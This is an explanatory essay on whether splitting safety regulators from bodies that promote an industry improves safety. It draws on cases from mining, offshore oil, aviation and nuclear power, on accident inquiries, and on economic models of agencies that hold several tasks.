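# Does Separating Safety Regulation from Industry Promotion Improve Safety? The Evidence from Mining, Offshore Oil, Aviation and Nuclear Power

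## What separating promotion from safety regulation means, and what would show that it works

In hazardous industries such as mining, offshore oil, aviation and nuclear power, governments commonly both help the industry to expand and make and enforce the rules that protect workers and the public. For much of the twentieth century, one public body often did both. The US Bureau of Mines developed mineral resources and inspected mines; the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) encouraged nuclear power and licensed reactors. After a disaster or years of criticism, governments have repeatedly split such bodies, reasoning that an agency with a stake in an industry's growth will regulate it too leniently. It is hard to tell whether the split makes the industry safer, because governments rarely reorganise a regulator without changing many other things at the same time.

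They also tend to decide quickly. Christopher Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?*, a study of regulators with several tasks, describes two cases. The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, and about a month later the US Department of the Interior announced that it would break up the Minerals Management Service, which sold offshore leases, collected the revenue and regulated the drilling. Japan announced that it would move its nuclear regulator to another part of government five months after the tsunami of March 2011 wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Carrigan writes that such reforms show only that policymakers believed structure mattered, or found reorganisation a workable response to public anger.

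### Promotion, regulation and the distance between them

Promotion here means government work to expand an industry: leasing, subsidy, marketing, revenue targets or a legal duty to encourage growth. Safety regulation means writing rules, licensing, inspecting and penalising to prevent harm. A body with a legal duty to do both has a dual mandate. Carrigan uses a wider term, multiple-purpose regulator, for any agency that combines regulation with an important non-regulatory task. That task need not be promotion, and the US tax service is included, so findings about the wider group may not apply to regulators that also promote an industry.

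Structural separation puts safety regulation and industry promotion in different bodies. Its advocates mostly want to prevent regulatory capture, which *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015) defines as a regulator serving the industry it regulates instead of the public. Separation removes one cause of capture, pressure from colleagues and superiors who want the industry to grow. Companies can still lobby the new regulator and hire its staff.

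The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in its 2018 guide to organising a nuclear regulator, gives two reasons for keeping regulators apart from promoters. Regulators can reach judgements and take enforcement action without unwarranted pressure, and they gain credibility with the public. A split might win public trust without preventing any accidents. Credibility seems to have weighed heavily in US mining. The official history of the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), in its entry *1973* (2015), gives the purpose of that year's split as avoiding "any appearance of a conflict of interest".

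Separation comes in degrees. In the slightest, the legislature removes the duty to promote from a body's statute but leaves its staff, chiefs and budget unchanged, as the US Congress did with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1996. A separate office goes a little further by giving the regulators their own chief inside the existing body. The AEC tried this in 1961, when it divided its work between a General Manager and a Director of Regulation, and in 1963 it moved the two staffs to different locations. If the regulator becomes a separate agency in the same ministry, regulator and promoter still answer to one minister but no longer to each other. Moving the regulator to a different ministry removes the shared minister. The greatest degree of separation is an independent commission, whose members serve fixed terms and take no orders from any minister.

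The international legal requirement for nuclear power is "effective separation", a phrase that IRDP's *Generic Guidance on Organizational Structure for a Reactor Regulatory Program* quotes for countries setting up a regulator. The phrase is vague enough that lawyers could argue for almost any of the five. Funding also complicates the ranking, because an agency with its own name and building may still be tied to the promoter through its budget. The IAEA advises that no part of government responsible for promoting nuclear technology should decide or approve the regulator's budget.

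The main splits are these.

| Split | Old body | New body | Degree of separation | What else changed within about three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US mining, 1973 | Bureau of Mines, Department of the Interior | Mining Enforcement and Safety Administration, Interior | Separate agency, same ministry | More inspections and compulsory fines under the 1969 Coal Act |
| US nuclear, 1975 | Atomic Energy Commission | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Independent commission | Browns Ferry reactor fire and new fire rules; first full-scale study of reactor accident risk |
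| US mining, 1978 | Mining Enforcement and Safety Administration, Interior | Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), Department of Labor | Different ministry | Compulsory training, mine rescue teams, more inspections, stronger rights for miners |
| UK offshore oil and gas, 1991 | Department of Energy | Health and Safety Executive | Different ministry | Compulsory safety cases (documents in which operators argue that an installation is acceptably safe); more inspectors |
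| US aviation, 1996 | FAA | FAA | Changed legal wording | Stricter rules for commuter airlines; a joint government and industry accident-prevention programme |
| US offshore oil and gas, 2011 | Minerals Management Service, then an interim bureau, Interior | Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, Interior | Separate agency, same ministry | Drilling moratorium; new rules on wells and safety management |
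| Japanese nuclear, 2012 | Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, economy ministry | Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached to the environment ministry | Independent commission, different ministry | New safety standards; almost every reactor shut down |

If separating the regulator from the promoter makes an industry safer, the reforms in the table that separated them further should have improved safety more. Seven cases in four industries are too few to test this properly, and the right-hand column shows why even a clear pattern could be disputed.

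### Independence from politicians

People often call a regulator "independent" without saying from whom. Carrigan and Poole distinguish two dimensions of a regulator's structure. Horizontal structure concerns which tasks the same body performs, including whether a safety regulator also promotes the industry. Vertical structure concerns how far elected politicians can direct the body. The usual ways to limit their control are boards with several members and fixed terms, a rule that politicians may remove an agency's head only for good cause, and funding from fees instead of annual appropriations. Carrigan and Poole treat independence from politicians as a continuum, partly because legal scholars who compared US agencies found no single feature common to all those called "independent".

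An agency can be free of a promotional role without being independent of the administration, and vice versa. The AEC had five commissioners and "extraordinary power and independence" (Buck, 1983, *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission*), and its employees were outside the civil service system. Yet the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 charged it with both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety, according to the NRC's *Our History*. MSHA has no role in promoting mining, but it sits in a cabinet department under a presidential appointee.

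The United States already had an independent nuclear commission before 1975, so that year's reform mainly took promotion away from the regulator. In 2012, Japan moved its regulator out of the ministry that promoted nuclear power and put it under a commission at the same time, so Japan's later reactor safety record cannot show which of the two changes mattered.

### What to count

Carrigan and Poole remark that central banks are easier to study than regulators because inflation is an agreed and measurable outcome. Safety can be measured in three ways, all of which can be misleading.

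Deaths and injuries are the measures closest to what the public cares about, but disasters are too rare to count over any ordinary period. Suppose an industry has one disaster every twenty years on average, at random. The chance of ten years without one is about 61% with no reform and about 78% if a reform halves the risk, so a quiet decade after a split is very weak evidence that the split worked. Deaths in everyday accidents are more numerous, but they rise and fall with the size of the industry, so analysts divide them by hours worked, tonnes mined or miles travelled. Those rates have faults too. Accident counts also miss slow harm such as black lung, the lung disease caused by coal dust, and injury counts depend on someone reporting the injuries.

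Precursor events are lesser failures that could have led to a disaster, such as a gas leak on a platform, a brief loss of control of a well, or two aircraft passing too close. They happen often enough to show a trend within a few years. But operators usually supply the reports, so a regulator that wins their trust, or threatens to fine them for not reporting, may receive more reports even as the industry gets safer. Also, not every minor failure is a step toward a major one, so a platform can reduce its small leaks and remain exposed to a blowout.

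Enforcement outputs are the regulator's own actions, such as inspections, citations, fines and closures. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (2014) also distinguishes a policy's outputs, and inputs such as its budget, from its outcomes. Outputs are popular measures because they are easy to count and change quickly after a reorganisation, but they are ambiguous. If inspectors go from 1,000 visits with three violations each to 2,000 visits with two each, citations rise from 3,000 to 4,000 even though the average workplace has fewer violations. Citations could also rise because the same number of visits found worse conditions.

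In a real example from road safety, the governor of Connecticut ordered in December 1955 that every driver convicted of speeding should lose their licence for at least thirty days. Campbell and Ross (1968), in *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding*, report that licence suspensions rose from 231 in the first half of 1955 to 5,398 in the first half of 1956, while arrests for speeding fell from 4,377 to 2,735. The rise in suspensions shows that the authorities carried out the policy. The fall in arrests might mean that drivers slowed down, or that police stopped fewer of them once the penalty became severe.

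### What would have happened anyway

The effect of a split is the difference between the harm that followed it and the harm that would have occurred without it. No one can observe what would have happened without the split (the counterfactual), so researchers have to estimate it. *Retrospective Analysis of US Federal Environmental Regulation*, a review of 24 environmental rules, describes building a credible counterfactual as the most demanding part of the analysis. A before-and-after comparison skips this step by assuming that harm would have continued at its old level. That assumption can fail in four common ways.

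An industry may already have been getting safer before the government split its regulator. In the invented figures below, better equipment cuts deaths by 5% a year, and the split happens at the end of year 5.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths if the split does nothing | 100 | 95 | 90 | 86 | 81 | 77 | 74 | 70 | 66 | 63 |
| Deaths if the split doubles the yearly fall | 100 | 95 | 90 | 86 | 81 | 73 | 66 | 59 | 53 | 48 |

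In the upper row, deaths average 90 a year before the split and 70 after it, but the whole fall would have happened anyway. In the lower row, the split does help, and the later average is 60. Simply comparing the averages before and after suggests that the split prevented about 30 deaths a year, when the gain over the existing trend is about 10. Data from more of the earlier years would show that trend, but analysts would still have to guess whether it would have lasted, since the easy improvements tend to come first.

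Simultaneous reforms are harder to deal with, because more data from earlier years cannot separate their effects. MSHA's *1977* (2015) lists what Congress enacted in the law that moved mine inspection to the Department of Labor: four inspections a year at underground mines and two at surface mines, compulsory training, rescue teams, protection for miners who complain, and an independent commission to review enforcement. Any of these could save lives, whichever department ran the inspections. Studying a longer period after the reform can make the problem worse by including the effects of later changes. The NRC opened in January 1975, and a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant followed in March 1979. The NRC then turned a limited programme of resident inspectors into a permanent one at every commercial plant, so a study that follows reactors into the 1980s also includes the effects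 of the response to Three Mile Island. Campbell (1969), in *Reforms as Experiments*, warns that a reform is a bundle of changes, and those who copy it may leave out the part that worked. A government that copied the 1978 move without the extra inspections might see no improvement in safety.

Regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad period to be followed by a more ordinary one, can also make a reform look more effective than it was. Campbell notes that in any series that fluctuates, even pure noise, the point after a record high will be lower on average. Connecticut had 324 road deaths in 1955, a record for the decade that probably prompted the crackdown. Deaths fell to 284 in 1956, and the governor claimed forty lives saved. Campbell and Ross plotted nine years instead of two and found that the drop was less than half the size of the previous year's rise and barely larger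 than several other drops in the series. They also found that deaths did not rise again in any year up to 1959, and Campbell eventually credited the crackdown with some benefit, though less than the governor had claimed. Splits that follow a disaster can be given too much credit in the same way. This is less of a risk with the AEC's split, because Congress acted after years of criticism, not after a reactor accident.

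Changes in reporting can also move the figures when safety has not changed. Recorded suicides in Prussia rose by 20% between 1882 and 1883, when the national civil service took over the records from local police. Campbell and Ross warn that administrative reforms very often bring changes in record-keeping, and a new safety agency has good reason to make such changes. A falling trend or a disaster year will usually make a split look more effective than it was, while better reporting tends to make it look like a failure.

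Before-and-after evidence is still useful. Campbell held that a rival explanation defeats a finding only if it is plausible in the particular case, and researchers can often check whether it is. Weather records, for example, would show whether 1956 was a dry year in Connecticut. Researchers could also compare Connecticut with other states, which had the same cars and medicine but no crackdown. For a split, the nearest equivalent is a comparison with the same industry in a country that did not reorganize its regulator. This can account for better equipment or a worldwide fall in drilling, but it cannot separate the effect of the new agency from that of a new rule that came into force at the same time.

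## What economic and political theory predicts

Economists and political scientists have modeled agencies with several tasks. Their models cannot supply the missing counterfactual, but they show when splitting an agency should improve safety, have no effect on it, or reduce it.

### A model of one agency with two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), a common starting point, examines how an employer should pay someone whose job has several parts. In one of its examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores will spend more time on the basic skills that tests measure and less on curiosity and creative thinking, which tests miss. The school may therefore do better to pay a flat salary.

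A regulator that also promotes its industry is in much the same position. In a simple special case of the model, the agency chooses an amount of promotion effort, p, and an amount of safety effort, s, to make this quantity as large as possible:

Bp + Cs − ½(p² + s² + 2gps)

B is the agency's reward for each unit of promotion effort, and C is its reward for each unit of safety effort. These rewards can take forms other than cash, such as a bigger budget or a minister's praise. The part after the minus sign is the burden of the work, which grows faster the more the agency does. The number g lies between −1 and 1 and measures how much harder work on one task makes the other. It is negative if work on one task makes the other easier.

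The agency will add safety effort until one more unit costs as much as it earns. That unit earns C and costs s + gp, so the best choice satisfies C = s + gp. The same reasoning for promotion gives B = p + gs. Putting p = B − gs into the first equation gives C = s + gB − g²s, and therefore:

s = (C − gB) / (1 − g²)

An agency with no task except safety simply sets s = C. The table keeps C at 1 throughout.

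| Agency | g | B | Promotion effort | Safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | – | – | – | 1 |
| Combined, tasks interfere | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Combined, tasks interfere, promotion pays double | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Combined, tasks help each other | −0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

When the tasks interfere with each other and the rewards are equal, the combined agency does a third less safety work than the separate one. Doubling the reward for promotion then ends safety work, even though the reward for safety is unchanged and nobody in the agency wants accidents. When the tasks help each other, splitting the agency would halve safety work. The sign of g, the interaction between the tasks, determines whether combining them reduces safety work, and B, the reward for promotion, affects by how much.

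In a real regulator, g is hard to measure because it combines several effects. The same engineers may have to review new projects and inspect old ones. Shutting an unsafe platform cuts oil revenue, so colleagues responsible for raising that revenue must work harder to meet their goal. Staff may also find it awkward to fine a company they were courting last week. Carrigan (2018), in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, attributes much of the trouble in agencies with many programmes to conflicts of this last kind, where an agency must support and restrain the same target. All of these effects raise g, but shared knowledge lowers it. For example, a geologist who has studied a reservoir to price a lease also knows something about the pressures a drilling crew will meet.

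Some of the interference would remain after a split. If the problem is a shortage of engineers, dividing them between two agencies leaves both short. The safety side gains a guaranteed share of the staff, but the government could have guaranteed that share without splitting the agency.

### Why safety tends to lose

Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task by rewarding it more or by rewarding the competing task less. With g at 0.5 and B, the reward for promotion, at 2, raising C, the reward for safety, from 1 to 1.75 would bring the combined agency's safety effort up to 1, the same as a separate agency's. Keeping C at 1 and cutting B to 1 would bring it up to 0.67.

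Stronger rewards for safety require a good measure of it. A minister can count leases and revenue, but a year without a disaster may reflect good inspection or good luck. If two tasks compete for a worker's effort and the employer cannot measure one of them at all, the employer can encourage that task only by weakening the reward for the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider an employer who divides many small tasks between two workers. They find that one worker should get the hard-to-measure tasks and the other the easy-to-measure ones, even if the workers are identical, because the employer can then reward measurable results strongly without drawing effort away from the rest. This result is the closest their model comes to supporting a separate safety regulator.

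They concede that employers cannot always divide work like this, since a worker paid by the piece can always work faster by taking less care. An official who approves drilling plans likewise has to choose between speed and care on every plan, and moving that official to a new agency will not remove the choice if politicians still press for quick approvals.

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applies this reasoning to US federal agencies. He expects them to neglect goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with goals that are easy to measure. This can happen without regulatory capture, even when staff want exactly what the legislature wants. The legislature cannot be sure that they do, so it judges them on the results it can see and rewards or punishes them with blunt tools such as hearings and budget cuts.

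Biber's main case is the US Forest Service, which favoured timber production over its other duties, such as protecting wildlife. Congress may have partly approved, since it asked for higher timber sales when it set the budget. A legislature that prefers growth can also underfund a separate safety agency. In the model, a split that cut C from 1 to 0.5 would produce a safety effort of 0.5, less than the 0.67 from a combined agency with B and C both at 1.

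### Clear missions and protected budgets

Officials rarely earn bonuses for results, but they care about their reputations. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, find that giving an agency several missions weakens this motive, and that it weakens further when outsiders are unsure which missions the agency is really pursuing. If deaths rise in an industry whose regulator handles only safety, people will conclude that its chiefs are bad at safety. If the chiefs also have a duty to increase output, they may have been concentrating on that, so the deaths are weaker evidence of their ability. A good safety record likewise earns them less credit. If the problem is unclear priorities, a law that ranked safety first might bring some of the benefit of separation without splitting the agency.

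*A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies* (Ting, 2002) models a legislature that gives an agency a budget but cannot see how the agency divides it between tasks. An agency that values one task more than the legislature does will shift money towards it. Splitting the agency prevents this, because each new body can spend only its own budget. But if an agency would do less of every task than the legislature wants, combining the tasks may work better, because the legislature can then offer an especially large reward for succeeding at all of them. Separation is therefore more likely to help when an agency favours promotion too much than when it does too little of both promotion and safety regulation.

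### Making collusion harder

Other models allow for companies buying off their regulators. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, show that dividing tasks and information among several self-interested regulators can protect against capture. Each regulator then knows only part of the information about a company, which makes it harder for the regulator and the company to strike a private deal.

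Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, apply a related idea to accidents. In their model, a company decides whether to pay for precautions. An official may inspect the company before any accident, and the same official or another may investigate afterwards. An inspector who finds that the company has skimped can report it or take a bribe, such as a campaign contribution or the promise of a later job, to keep quiet.

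The model assumes that the larger a bribe is, the greater the share of its value lost in handing it over, so the company prefers to spread its payments. If one official does both jobs, the company can pay in every circumstance. If a separate investigator might uncover the deal after an accident, the company has fewer occasions to pay and must pay more on each. Suppose that the inspector's silence is worth 100 to the company, and that a bribe of x is worth only x − x²/400 to the inspector. With one official, the company can offer 100 every time, which is worth 75 to the official. If a separate investigator would expose the deal one time in five, the company can offer 125 the other four times. It still pays 100 on average, but the inspector's average benefit falls to about 69. The government can therefore keep the inspector honest with a reward of about 69 instead of 75.

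The saving disappears if large bribes are as easy to hand over as small ones. It may shrink if the company can also bribe the investigator, because the government then has to reward both officials for honesty. Hiriart and colleagues find that separating the officials changes nothing if they are already honest.

Neither collusion model includes a body that promotes the industry. Both separate regulators from one another, much as Canada did when it took air accident investigation away from its Department of Transport, which had also set the safety standards, run airports and licensed the airlines. The models therefore support the splits between regulation and promotion in mining, offshore oil and nuclear power only by analogy.

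### The case for keeping the tasks together

The US Federal Reserve sets monetary policy and also supervises banks. In 2010, after the financial crisis, a House committee considered whether it should keep doing both. As Carrigan recounts, the Federal Reserve's chairman, Ben Bernanke, and a former chairman, Paul Volcker, argued that its expertise made it uniquely qualified to oversee large banks. Supporters added that contact with banks gave it data for monetary policy and helped it decide when to lend in an emergency. Critics replied that large banks had failed under its supervision, and that it might use monetary policy to protect struggling banks and so hide its own mistakes. Congress let the Federal Reserve keep supervising banks but gave consumer protection to a new bureau, which was formally part of the Federal Reserve but had its own head, appointed by the president.

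Carrigan (2018), in *Clarity or collaboration*, models the choice between one agency and two. Combining missions does damage because staff become unsure which comes first. A single agency can still be the better choice, because missions with conflicting goals may require coordinated work. Selling offshore leases and policing offshore wells, for example, have different aims, but both depend on geological data and petroleum engineers. Separate offices within one agency can reduce the confusion, but staff lose some of the contact that made combining the missions worthwhile. Carrigan and Poole add that informal features, such as the distance between offices and the professional backgrounds of staff, can reinforce or undo the formal structure.

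If politicians choose structures for these reasons, they will tend to combine tasks where coordination matters most and split them where the conflict is worst. A simple comparison of combined and separate agencies would then partly reflect those differences in the agencies' work.

A combined agency also has to weigh the benefits of safety measures against their downsides. Biber gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which must keep unsafe drugs off the market and get good ones to patients quickly. An agency with only the first duty would have little reason to approve drugs quickly.

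If g is 0.5 and B and C are both 1 in the two-task model, and these rewards match the true value of the work to the public, the combined agency's choice produces a net benefit of 0.67. If the interference came only from confused staff, a split removes it, and both efforts and the net benefit rise to 1. But the interference may be a real cost to others that each separate agency would ignore, such as lost oil production while a platform is shut. Both efforts also rise to 1 in this case, but the net benefit falls to 0.5. Safety effort rises by the same amount in both cases, so a better safety record alone cannot show that a split increased the net benefit.

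### Where the conflict goes

Somebody still has to choose between growth and safety after the regulator is separated from the promoter. Biber imagines separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same public land. They would need another body to settle their disputes, and that body would face the same conflict between goals. When a regulator and a promoter share a ministry, the minister has to settle their disputes. Moving the regulator to a different ministry passes the disputes to the cabinet or the president. Even an independent commission depends on politicians for its statute and often for its budget.

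Passing the conflict between safety and promotion up to a minister may still help. Inside a single agency, a manager can resolve it by quietly dropping an inspection. A minister who overrules a separate regulator faces officials who may object in public. But the minister probably knows less about drilling than the manager and may have a revenue target to meet.

Biber also describes leaving both tasks with one agency and having an outside agency check the result. Under the Endangered Species Act, the US Fish and Wildlife Service reviews other agencies' projects to ensure they do not drive species to extinction, and citizens can enforce the law in court. This protects the neglected goal without a reorganisation, though it can lead to a lot of litigation.

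### How to tell the theories apart

Most arguments for separation predict more safety work after a split, so a rise in inspections does little to show which argument is right. They differ more on where a split should help and what other effects it should have.

| Theory | Where a split should help most | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion and safety interfere | Where promotion brings large rewards | Safety work falls in industry booms before the split but not after it |
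| Promotion and safety help each other | Nowhere; safety should get worse | Duplicated work, and hazards known to one agency but missed by the other |
| Unclear missions weaken effort | Where outsiders cannot tell which goal comes first | Some improvement from ranking the goals in law, with no change of agency |
| The agency diverts safety money | Where the agency is keener on promotion than the legislature is | Safety's share of spending rises and stays higher |
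| Companies collude with officials | Where capture is serious | New officials report violations that their predecessors had concealed |
| The conflict moves upwards | Where regulator and promoter no longer share a minister | Little change from a new agency inside the same ministry |

The formula predicts that a boom, which raises B, reduces safety effort in a combined agency but not in a separate one. With g at 0.5, each unit added to B cuts the combined agency's safety effort by 0.67, until it reaches zero. The oil price is a rough stand-in for B offshore, so a researcher could check whether inspections per platform fell when the price rose, and whether that link ended after the split. The test is imperfect because oil companies may also hire inspectors away from the government during a boom, whichever agency employs them.

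The 1996 change to the FAA's statute altered only the agency's stated purpose, so it is relevant to the theory of unclear missions. If the problem is instead interference between tasks, new wording should achieve little unless it also changes what the agency's managers gain from promoting aviation.

Budget increases after a split are harder to interpret. Hiriart and colleagues predict that separating officials makes more investigation worthwhile and may therefore enlarge regulatory budgets. If so, some of the improvement that the extra money buys is an effect of the split, although analysts usually treat the money as a confounder. Legislatures also spend more on safety after disasters without reorganising anything. Comparing budgets after disasters that led to a split with budgets after disasters that did not would help to distinguish the effect of the split from that of the disaster.

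## What accident inquiries concluded about regulators with two missions

Five public inquiries between 1979 and 2012 considered whether a regulator's structure had made an industry less safe, and they reached different conclusions. An inquiry can question inspectors, read memos sent to ministers and ask why nobody acted, so it has a better chance than a statistician of finding out if officials dropped a safety measure for the sake of growth.

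### Two British answers on offshore safety

In September 1978 the British government set up a committee under J. H. Burgoyne, a consultant and professor of industrial safety, to review the rules on offshore safety rather than to investigate an accident. According to Hansard (1980), the official record of debates in Parliament, the committee met 40 times in about a year, made 14 visits and considered 65 written submissions. Its members included two consultants to the oil industry, the managing director of Lloyd's Register, which certified platforms, and two trade union officials.

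The committee's terms of reference did not cover the choice of regulator, but members considered it because three government bodies shared regulation and their rules overlapped or conflicted. All agreed that one agency should lead. The majority chose the Department of Energy's petroleum engineering division, which also employed the government's experts on oilfield development. The two union officials, Roger Lyons and John Miller, wrote a note of dissent favouring the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulated most workplaces on land. They argued that a department could face a conflict of interest if it both sponsored an industry and regulated its safety.

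Hamish Gray, the energy minister, defended the majority's choice in Parliament. He said safety inspectors needed constant access to geologists and reservoir engineers, and the government had too few of these specialists to split them up. David Owen, for the Labour opposition, replied that inspectors would keep their knowledge if they moved, as nuclear inspectors had when they joined the HSE. He said that keeping them in the Department of Energy was "asking a man to divide his loyalties", because there they also had to help get as much oil ashore as possible.

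Neither side had much evidence on results. The closest came from Norway, where the energy ministry had handed offshore safety to the labour ministry at the end of 1978. One company that worked in both countries' waters told the committee that the Norwegian inspectors were tougher. The majority had the impression that Norway's rules were "more rigidly and less knowledgeably enforced". Owen took this to mean that industry opposed the HSE for fear of the expense, but it also fits the majority's worry that inspectors outside an energy ministry would know less about oil. The government sided with the majority, and from February 1981 the division had effective responsibility for offshore safety, with four inspectors on loan from the HSE (minister's answer, Hansard 1981).

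In July 1988 explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, heard 260 witnesses over 13 months, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *UKOOA PROPOSES SINGLE REGULATORY ENTITY*. The Department of Energy had inspected the platform in June 1987 and again in June 1988. Both inspections missed faults that were easy to find, and Vielvoye (1990) quotes Cullen's verdict that they were "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of ...".

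Cullen blamed a lasting shortage of inspectors and poor guidance, but he also doubted that the inspectors' method of checking samples of a platform's equipment and procedures could work at all. The disaster began when the night shift restarted a pump without knowing that other workers had removed its safety valve. The permit system that should have warned them had failed, and Cullen found that this was not an isolated mistake. He wanted a regulator that would audit how a company managed safety.

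Cullen recommended moving offshore safety to the HSE, apparently on grounds of competence rather than conflict of interest. John Wakeham, the energy secretary, told Parliament that Cullen had not decided the matter on the question of independence and had found no evidence that the department put production before safety (Hansard (1990)). Wakeham's summary deserves some caution because he was defending his own department, but it fits the rest of Cullen's findings. Cullen designed a new system based on safety cases and then considered who should run it, choosing the HSE "on balance" (Hansard (1991)). The HSE already handled similar safety reports from large chemical plants on land. Cullen also wanted one offshore regulator in place of several, as the oil companies' own association had proposed to him. Later accounts tend to blur Cullen's reasons with other people's. Energy Voice, an industry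 news site, explains the transfer by adding that some people saw the department's two roles as a conflict of interest, as Lyons and Miller certainly did.

The department's role in promoting the industry might still explain why it had too few inspectors. Frank Dobson, Labour's energy spokesman, said that when Piper Alpha exploded the department had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations, and that nine of the 46 jobs in its safety section were vacant. He added that the department spent more on publicity than on its offshore safety inspectorate. Wakeham replied that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980, and that the department had struggled to recruit because others wanted the same skills. The two men were evidently counting different people at different dates. The vacancies could have arisen because the department neglected safety to produce more oil, or because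 oil companies kept outbidding it for engineers. Cullen's finding makes it less likely that officials knowingly traded safety for output, but it doesn't settle whether ministers gave safety too small a budget because they cared more about oil.

### Three Mile Island and a regulator already separated

When a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted in March 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had been free of any duty to promote nuclear power for more than four years. President Carter appointed a commission, chaired by John Kemeny, to investigate. That October, the Kemeny Commission concluded that the NRC could not ensure an acceptable level of safety with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes.

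The Kemeny Commission found that the NRC had no good system for learning from operating experience and was too preoccupied with licensing new plants. For example, NRC staff had looked into an incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but the agency did not alert other plants with similar reactors. In September 1977, a relief valve at Davis-Besse stuck open, and operators misread their instruments and cut off emergency cooling water, much as the operators at Three Mile Island would do eighteen months later. Davis-Besse was running at low power and escaped damage.

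They still placed some blame on promotion, writing that some of the old Atomic Energy Commission's promotional outlook survived in the NRC, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience before safety. One sign was its reluctance to apply new standards to plants that already had licences. This is unsurprising, since the NRC had inherited its regulatory staff from the older agency. The finding could mean that separation does little, or that it works slowly, as new people replace the old ones. Evidence on whether newer recruits were stricter than inherited staff would help show which.

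The commission's remedy also conflicts with the usual case for independence. It proposed replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator who would answer to the president, because it thought divided leadership had managed the agency badly. Congress and the White House rejected the idea (House Oversight Committee, 2012), and a reorganisation in 1980 strengthened the chairman's powers instead.

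### Fukushima

Japan's parliamentary commission on the Fukushima meltdowns came closer than any other inquiry to tracing a disaster to a regulator's lack of independence. Led by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, it interviewed 1,167 people and reported in July 2012. It called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. The commission judged that NISA lacked real independence from either the ministry or the utilities.

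The inquiry found that NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity at Fukushima Daiichi. NISA also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this risk, but issued no specific order. It also found that in the early 1990s, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission told utilities that they need not plan for a long power failure, then asked them to write the justification for that decision. In March 2011 the tsunami knocked out the power, and the reactors overheated.

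These findings show that the regulator did what companies wanted, but it is less clear how much the ministry's promotional work contributed. According to the Diet commission, utilities feared that new requirements would force them to shut reactors and would help their opponents in court, and regulators largely went along with the utilities. Regulators also depended on the utilities for technical knowledge, a problem that moving a regulator to another ministry does not solve by itself.

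The Nuclear Safety Commission was not part of the economy ministry, which makes it harder to blame the ministry alone. But the Commission was not fully separate from promotion either, because at the time it relied for its staff on the government's science agency, which promoted nuclear research. Kurokawa and his colleagues warned that replacing people or renaming institutions would not be enough, and traced much of the trouble to habits of deference across Japanese government and business.

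### Deepwater Horizon and the case against blaming structure

President Obama's national commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill, which reported in January 2011, put more weight on promotion than Cullen had. It concluded that the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which handled leasing, revenue and safety, had from its creation "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling", which conflicted with its duty to keep drilling safe. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, which quotes this, reports that the commission also found the agency short of money, technical expertise and adequate rules.

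The companies were responsible for the immediate causes. The cement at the bottom of the well failed, the crew misread a pressure test that should have revealed the problem, and they noticed too late that oil and gas were rising. The commission faulted MMS for not requiring this test or specifying how to do it. MMS had also been considering since the early 1990s whether to require formal safety management systems, but it still did not require them in April 2010. The commission argued that a regulator less tied to revenue would have closed such gaps sooner, though it did not identify an official who left out a safeguard on this well to protect revenue.

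Carrigan, who studied MMS, disputes that its combined functions caused the disaster. He first points out that the agency was already divided internally. Revenue collection had its own division, based mainly in Colorado, while the staff who oversaw drilling in the Gulf worked mainly in Louisiana. The agency's most notorious scandal before the spill took place in the revenue division. In 2008 Interior's inspector general accused 19 workers connected with a programme that took royalties in oil and gas instead of cash, and found that nine had accepted gifts from industry. The programme's staff, a group of about 50 people according to Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time*, did not approve wells. Carrigan also finds that formally dividing MMS's missions after the spill barely changed how its staff worked together, as one would expect if they had already been working apart.

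That argument applies better to revenue collection than to leasing. The same offshore division handled leasing, the assessment of oil reserves and safety regulation. Selling leases promotes the industry directly, and the distance between Colorado and Louisiana didn't separate leasing from safety regulation. A month after the explosion, the inspector general also reported that some inspectors at an MMS office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had accepted sports tickets and hunting trips from companies they regulated. This is evidence of capture, though a separate safety agency with the same inspectors could have had the same problem.

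Carrigan's second line of evidence is that politicians and the public wanted more drilling. In 1995 Congress waived royalties on many new deep-water leases, and record lease sales followed in 1997 and 1998. A 2006 law required MMS to try to lease 8.3 million acres within a year. Nearly 70% of that area had previously been closed to drilling. Carrigan also counted the non-budget congressional hearings at which staff of MMS or its successors testified.

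| Period | All hearings | Finding oil and gas | Leasing | Environment | Regulation | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–1995 | 77 | 28 | 25 | 41 | 22 | 24 |
| 1996–2009 | 41 | 20 | 14 | 13 | 1 | 20 |
| 2010 | 14 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 13 | 1 |
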